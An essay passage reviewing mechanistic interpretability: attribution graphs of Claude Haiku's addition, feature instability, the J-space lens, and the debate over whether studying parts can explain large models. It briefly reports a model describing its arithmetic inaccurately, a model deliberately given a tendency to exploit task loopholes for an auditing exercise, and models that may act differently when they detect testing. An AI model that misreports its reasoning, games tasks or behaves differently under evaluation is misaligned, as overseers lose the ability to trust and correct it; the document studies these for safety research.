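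The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still. They often leave out "boring" features that the model needs, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for. The published losses therefore cover only the automatic steps, not the work of interpreting a graph and reducing it to a diagram.

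### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were much worse many layers after a change than one layer after it.

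Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. When attention is frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows almost automatically from the arithmetic, so only the indirect effects are informative. To change the model's answer, the researchers also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. They suspect that setting features to zero is too weak because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

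Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes that reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

### Adding 36 and 59

One of the clearest successes is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku correctly completes with 95. One path in the graph estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to give "near 92". Another path finds the last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "ends in 5". A third path estimates the size with moderate precision.

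Knowing only that the sum of two numbers below 100 ends in 5 leaves 20 candidates, and the estimate "near 92" alone leaves perhaps a dozen. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. With an estimate of 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. The features on each path raise the scores of the answers they fit, and 95 fits both, so the model does not literally search for the closest number.

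The last-digit path needs an intermediate step for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is the sum of an amount u that depends on the first number and an amount v that depends on the second. It follows that

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

A feature that works in a single step adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the two numbers. Haiku has features that work like entries in an addition table, such as "6 + 9", and later features combine the entries that share a result.

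When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the "ends in 6" features, Haiku answered 98, which was still about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. Haiku answered 91 instead, so this explanation is only approximately right. Inhibiting the rough-size features disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

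Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. The graph for that prompt contained the same features as before. The explanation resembled those in Haiku's training data and did not describe Haiku's own computation.

### Interchangeable or complementary paths

The size and last-digit paths are complementary rather than interchangeable, because Haiku needs both to answer 95. Damage to one path produces a wrong number, not a complete failure.

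The same is true of a prompt that asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. One path raises the scores of sports in general, and another raises basketball and lowers football. Inhibiting either path has a large effect on the score for "basketball". Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths for almost every prompt they investigated, but this is not evidence that backups are common.

The rough and moderately precise paths in the addition circuit may still overlap somewhat, because both estimate size. The published interventions on this prompt inhibit only one group at a time, so they do not show whether either path can compensate for the loss of the other.

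The interventions are also poorly suited to finding backups. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed while they changed features, so no head could respond by reading from a different position. They also fixed the MLP outputs within the layers they changed. These choices make it easier to test a particular connection, but they block some of the ways a model might repair itself.

Haiku also uses one part for several jobs, which is different from using several parts for one job. The "6 + 9" feature is active in academic citations where the year of publication can be worked out from the journal's volume number. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A test using only plain arithmetic would have missed this use.

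### Whether features are stable units

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger the transcoder, the more specific its features tended to be, so a feature's meaning depends partly on how many features the researchers decided to train.

The penalty on active features helps to explain this. Suppose a model represents red things that aren't square, square things that aren't red, and red squares equally often. A dictionary with the features "red" and "square" describes all three using an average of 4/3 active features. Adding a "red square" feature lowers the average to 1, and both dictionaries can be perfectly accurate. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, in which the "red" feature is active only for red things that aren't square, and no feature is active for everything red.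 Researchers have found real features of this kind, such as one for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

No dictionary size is best in every respect. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model more accurately, and their features scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. But their features were less general, and the transcoders were slightly less faithful to the model when researchers disturbed it.

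The features found can also depend on the random weights from which a dictionary's training begins, which are set by a seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, a closely related way of finding features. If two dictionaries trained on the same model contain different features, the difference is in the descriptions, not the model. A feature that appears with only one seed may still help to predict behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model itself has such a unit.

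Researchers can stop looking for a single correct dictionary size. "Matryoshka" autoencoders try to keep general and specific features in one dictionary, and other methods group related features after training. Ameisen and colleagues thought these approaches might help with feature splitting.

Another response is to use neurons, which are part of the model and so do not vary with the seed of a second round of training. Yavuz's exhaustive tests of small groups used them directly. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on interpretability and reconstruction, but expected graphs of raw neurons to yield insights too.

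### The J-space as a higher level

The model's own vocabulary provides another set of units. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word a direction in the model's activity. Let h be the running total at some layer, and h(final) the running total at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The lens is a table of numbers,

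J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h,

which records how much each part of the final total changes when one part of h changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those that the current activity would, across many contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

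Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the activity that a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25, can express. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so describing the model by its J-space discards at least 90% of the variance.

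Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

To test whether the J-space affects the model's reasoning, researchers swapped one word direction for another and left the rest of the activity unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

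The lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so one would expect them to have an effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found a direction for each concept without using the lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside, and swapped each part separately. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer questions with an unstated step.

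| What they swapped | Success in naming an item | Success in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because success meant reaching the top five words in the naming task but the top word in the question task. The J-space part contained only about 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the questions, yet it had most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the concept acted mainly by changing the J-space. This is much better evidence for a useful level of description than a readable list of words would be.

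### A useful description or a law

The J-space supports some predictions across tasks. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap from France to China to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. But the basic swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Success was more likely when the original concept had been strongly present in the J-space before the swap, so measuring that presence helps indicate when to trust the prediction.

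The J-space has its own law only if its present contents determine its next contents. An experiment with line lengths suggests that they do not. When the model continued a passage with lines of similar length, it broke its own lines at about the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. When researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46. That number must have come from information outside the J-space. Passages with different line lengths could therefore have the same J-space contents at one stage and different contents later.

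The J-space does not determine the output either. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Suppressing the J-space more broadly also had selective effects. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The J-space is therefore best understood as a useful description of one kind of processing, which includes reporting and multi-step reasoning, rather than as a complete higher level of the model.

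The basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, and the poor results for number words may mean that the model represents small numbers in some other way. The model also only partly resembles the brain, because it has no clearly separate processors and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating in loops.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, write that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication. Outside researchers can attempt one, since lens readouts are available for some open models.

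A replication could also test how close the J-space comes to having a law. Researchers would predict its contents at a later layer, first from its contents at an earlier layer and then from the model's full activity at that earlier layer. If using the full activity improved the prediction only slightly for some kinds of task, the J-space would be an approximately closed level for those tasks. The swaps cannot settle this because they only show the effect of changing one concept while everything else stays the same.

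## The argument that studying parts cannot explain large models

The J-space describes a language model at a level above its neurons and features. Some researchers think that work on large models should have begun at such a level instead of with the parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online publication AI Frontiers, make the case in three steps:

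1. Large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Such systems resist explanation from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of single neurons.
3. More than a decade of mechanistic interpretability has produced almost no lasting results.

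They conclude that researchers should start with higher-level properties, put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, and plan on the assumption that it won't succeed. They don't ask anyone to abandon it altogether.

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can accept the first step. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions but don't design the resulting structure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", because researchers know every weight and every operation and still don't understand the whole. Both works nevertheless defend the field, so the dispute is mostly about the other two steps.

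### Whether complex systems resist explanation from parts

Meteorologists can ignore molecules because temperature, pressure and wind predict a good deal about their own future values. This level comes close to having its own law. Anyone who wants to treat a language model the same way first has to find variables that predict as well, and the J-space shows that a readable set of high-level variables may not determine what happens next. Biology supports the argument less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that biologists don't start from subatomic particles, but they do start from genes and ion channels. The yeast researchers, for example, recovered whole pathways from the growth of cells with particular genes deleted or weakened.

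A *Book Review* of the biologist Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology* opens with an engineer who refused to analyse an electronic circuit that a biologist had evolved on a computer, because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. The reviewer used to think organisms and deep neural networks were hopelessly tangled too, and Alon's book was a major reason the reviewer's view changed.

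Alon analysed a network of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 424 nodes and 519 connections. If every connection had a random target, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to its own source, so we would expect 519/424, or about 1.2, self-regulating nodes. The real network has 40. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance. Such a loop can filter out brief signals. If Z needs both X and Y, a brief pulse of X ends before enough Y has built up to activate Z.

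Biologists call these recurring patterns motifs. They are good evidence that a system can be understandable even though nobody designed it to be. But the filter is a property of X, Y and Z connected together, so measuring each one separately would not reveal it. Motifs are therefore a reason to look inside a system, but they don't support one-step models of it.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explanations in the life sciences normally span several levels. Researchers divide a capacity into sub-functions, look for the part that performs each one, then repeat the process inside that part. Kästner and Crook's main example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies images. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters in five layers. Chris Olah and colleagues grouped its neurons into families by what they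 respond to, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors. They found that edge-like filters combine into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves.

The detectors might have been recognising particular curved objects instead of curves in general, so Olah and colleagues tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network's responses closely resembled the original's. This is a harder test than removing parts, since a badly wrong explanation is unlikely to produce working curve detectors. It does not rule out other ways of detecting curves in InceptionV1. Curves are also a convenient subject because people can say exactly what a curve is before they start looking, which is much harder to do for deception.

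Kästner and Crook think decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can only learn how far a given network decomposes by seriously trying to decompose it. They are more hopeful about networks than about brains, partly because researchers can read every weight and carry out any intervention exactly. But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated chip, and most of their methods still revealed little about how it worked. Exact access eliminates measurement error, but researchers still have to discover which parts belong together.

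### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott also expect failure because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

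*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses a related position, that a faithful explanation becomes more complex as the system does, until it is too complex to use. The rate depends partly on how much of the system's structure is repeated. InceptionV1, for example, has families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and one description covers a whole family.

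The argument also conflates explaining a whole model with explaining one part of it. Nobody expects a paragraph to explain everything a model does, but a few sentences are enough to explain the 50,000 parameters of the curve circuit. A short explanation also doesn't always imply that a simpler system could do the same thing. The diffusion equation fits on one line, but ink still needs all of its molecules to spread. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose, so a rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee that it is safe.

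Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases matters for guarantees. A short explanation captures the general pattern but leaves out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. Suppose a simple account correctly predicts 99.9% of the decisions of a system that scans luggage for weapons. Over a million bags, it is wrong about 1,000, and these could include most of the bags that contain weapons. This seriously limits short explanations at every level of description. An account in terms of a few high-level concepts also leaves out exceptions, so the argument gives no reason to prefer it to an account in terms of circuits.

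Both sides accept that the field relies on an unproven assumption. Hendrycks and Hiscott say nobody has established that AI reasoning consists of processes humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the same assumption as a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism. The weaker version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true, but they offer no argument that it is.

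### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their third step with five lines of research:

- **Feature visualisation** generates images that strongly activate a neuron. The images are often hard to interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
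- **Single neurons in BERT**, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. With a different set of sentences, the same neurons seemed to respond to another.
- **A circuit in Chinchilla**, a model with 70 billion parameters, took researchers at Google DeepMind months to find. Its parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- **Sparse autoencoders** did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind gave them a lower priority in March 2025.

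This is a poor record, but not all of it comes from mechanistic interpretability. A saliency map, for example, relates a decision to the input without explaining the steps in between. Kästner and Crook cite the limits of methods like this as a reason to do *more* mechanistic research, since separate tools do not show how a network works as a whole. The failures with BERT and Chinchilla are more relevant, because in both cases an explanation of internal parts stopped working when conditions changed. The list also leaves out Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had appeared two months earlier, although these also have serious limits.

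Studying parts has explained some behavior of large models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image shows where the mistake came from but not why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Although these neurons are a tiny part of the model, Kästner and Crook point out that knowing about them makes it easy to predict how other labels will affect CLIP.

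Amodei relies on the same idea when he says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing. He describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but he does not say whether the teams that used the tools did better than the others.

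A poor record doesn't show whether a problem is impossible or only hard. Physicists, for example, took decades to explain superconductivity after they had the laws they needed. But a poor record is still worth considering when deciding how to divide a research budget, which is the decision Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly want to influence.

### Predicting a system without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, raises a different objection, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not like this, because an astronomer can calculate the planet's position millions of years from now without working through all the time in between. The post argues that ecosystems are often irreducible, and that an advanced AI acting in a complicated environment plausibly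 would be too. In that case, even someone who understood the AI's circuits would have no quicker way to predict its behaviour than to run it in that exact environment.

Coarse models can still make reliable but limited predictions about such a system. An ecologist may be able to forecast the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. The post therefore recommends simple safety measures, such as restricting what an AI can do, over plans that depend on reading its internal data.

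This is close to Bedau's idea of weak emergence, where one can derive the whole only by simulating it. Other forum writers start from emergence and reach a milder conclusion. They argue that even with perfect knowledge of water molecules, we would have to run a full simulation to learn how water behaves in a new situation. They conclude that researchers should study AI models at several levels at once, which still leaves plenty of work for people who study circuits.

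A commenter on the post replied that fine detail can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it. But someone who found that it searches through possible moves and strongly favours winning positions could predict that it will usually win. Likewise, researchers might find that a model checks whether it is being tested, and that its behaviour depends on the result, even if they could not predict any single action.

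The post also gives no proof that AI systems are irreducible, only an analogy with ecology. And it quotes ecologists who say that complex ecosystems are often easy to explain in hindsight, so irreducibility limits forecasting more than explanation. Researchers needed no shortcut to explain how Haiku adds 36 and 59, because they could run the model on that sum and look at the features involved. The objection is stronger when a model acts over a long time in a changing environment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a similar limit. A model may be only one component of a system that includes software tools and other models, and explaining the model may not explain what the system does.

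### Multiple realisability

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, traces a third argument, from philosophy, to two influential examples. Hilary Putnam's example was a square peg that fits a square hole but not a round one. The shapes explain this whether the peg is wood or steel, and describing its atoms would obscure the reason. Jerry Fodor's example was money. Coins, banknotes and bank balances can all obey the same economic law, but they share no physical property that a physicist would find interesting. Anti-reductionists conclude that when a higher-level property has many different realisations, a theory of the parts cannot provide the explanations or laws that involve it.

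Butterfield believes that a 1999 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober refutes this. An explanation in terms of atoms isn't false or unimportant just because one in terms of shape may be more convenient. We can also derive a higher-level law by defining the higher-level property as a list of its realisations, joined by "or". Sober asked whether anyone would call a law inexplicable just because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'".

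The room with three lamps is a small example. The room is light if at least one lamp is on, which is true in seven of the eight possible combinations. Any one lamp is enough to read by, so people can read whenever the room is light. This law holds for all seven combinations, and we can derive it using only facts about the lamps.

Butterfield defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, and reduction as deduction with the help of suitable definitions. The same behaviour can therefore be both emergent and reducible. For example, the bell curve of a random walk looks nothing like a single step but follows from the step rule. The derivation doesn't need a list of possible rules, because a rule affects the curve only through the mean and variance of a step.

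Such a summary is not always available, and a list can be impossibly long. If any one of 100 parts is enough, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries. Butterfield's reply shows that multiple realisability does not rule out reduction in principle, but not that anyone could carry out the reduction or learn much from reading it. A more practical option, which he accepts, is to give a separate reduction for each kind of realisation. A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on one kind of prompt is something like one of these separate reductions.

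Some forum writers apply the idea to neural networks, where many different internal patterns can produce the same behaviour and self-repair can preserve a behaviour after a part is removed. This is a good warning, since finding one pattern behind a behaviour doesn't rule out others. But this doesn't make the search pointless. Putnam and Fodor were concerned with what different objects have in common, such as all pegs or all money. To explain one network with fixed weights, researchers need only the patterns that this network uses.

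Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope to identify these patterns with a standard they call explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network's activity at every layer, not just its final output. This would rule out many explanations that get only the output right, but it would sometimes leave more than one. For example, both rival gates in Méloux and colleagues' XOR circuit would pass.

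### Starting from higher levels

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Its basic units are patterns of activity across many neurons, and researchers use it to identify characteristics such as honesty and then strengthen or suppress them.

In a simple version, researchers record a model's activity while it responds honestly and while it responds dishonestly, then subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. With only two neurons, the averages might be (3, 1) for honest responses and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The difference is (2, −1), so adding a multiple of it to the model's activity should push the model towards honesty. Researchers don't need to know what either neuron does on its own or how the model computes the pattern.

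Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they and others have used the approach to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and resist attacks. These results would be valuable if they hold up, but they only show that the approach can control a model. Pushing a model in a direction that makes it more honest can work without explaining why it was dishonest. That direction may also be only one of several patterns associated with dishonesty, so multiple realisability is as much a problem for this approach as for circuits.

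They also argue that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, and that the organisation of the parts must therefore matter more than the parts. But as with yeast genes, removing a layer may do no harm because the layer has a backup, or only because the test doesn't depend on it. To find out which is true, researchers have to look at what the layers do.

Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Hendrycks and Hiscott present representation engineering as an alternative to it, whereas Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as one kind. Kästner and Crook use the term for any coordinated attempt to find a network's working components, including components spread over many neurons.

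### Where the laboratories stand

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its most ambitious goal, complete reverse-engineering, to work on specific safety problems and check its progress with measurable tasks. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying simple approaches first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only if they fail.

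The team's leader, Neel Nanda, is one of the founders of the field. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering of the model's activity worked better than complex methods. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. But in remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the field has already achieved things useful for safety and can achieve more, and he has not adopted Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of its results.

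Anthropic's target is more ambitious. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he hoped it would eventually work like an MRI scan for AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that this comparison supports their side, because an MRI scan shows which brain regions are active and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron. Anthropic's own J-space study of July 2026 moved some way toward that higher-level approach by working with whole words.

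### Three different conclusions

The arguments in this debate support at least three conclusions. These are easy to confuse because each is a reason to be dissatisfied with lists of parts, but they lead to different predictions.

| Conclusion | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Parts are insufficient | Adding up separate measurements of parts predicts behaviour poorly. Testing combinations and intermediate levels improves the predictions. |
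| Parts are useless | Knowing about the parts never improves on what behavioural tests and higher-level measurements already provide. |
| Higher levels suffice | Once researchers know the higher-level state, further detail about the parts does not improve their predictions, even in unfamiliar conditions. |

The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. GPT-2 kept predicting the right name without its main name-mover heads, and repeated searches for the circuit behind a single behaviour have found circuits with little in common.

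The second is false as a general claim. Wang and colleagues' circuit helped them find sentences on which GPT-2 makes mistakes, and the graph of Haiku's addition correctly implied how one intervention would change the last digit. A weaker version could still be true, in which studying parts works but takes more effort than it is worth. DeepMind's disappointing result with sparse autoencoders supports this weaker version on one task.

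The third conclusion fails for the J-space, which did not contain the line lengths the model was evidently using. It might hold for another set of variables, or within a limited range of conditions, just as the crab's current rhythm is enough to predict its later rhythm at ordinary temperatures but not in extreme heat. Hendrycks and Hiscott claim only that higher levels are "often enough", which is harder to test because they don't say when.

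Their advice about funding depends on a comparison that none of these results provides. Four teams could receive the same model and the same amount of time, then predict its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. One team would use only behavioural tests, a second would add high-level directions, a third would add circuits instead, and the fourth would use all three. If parts are useless, the team with circuits should do no better than the team with only behavioural tests. If higher levels suffice, the team with directions should do as well as the team with all three.
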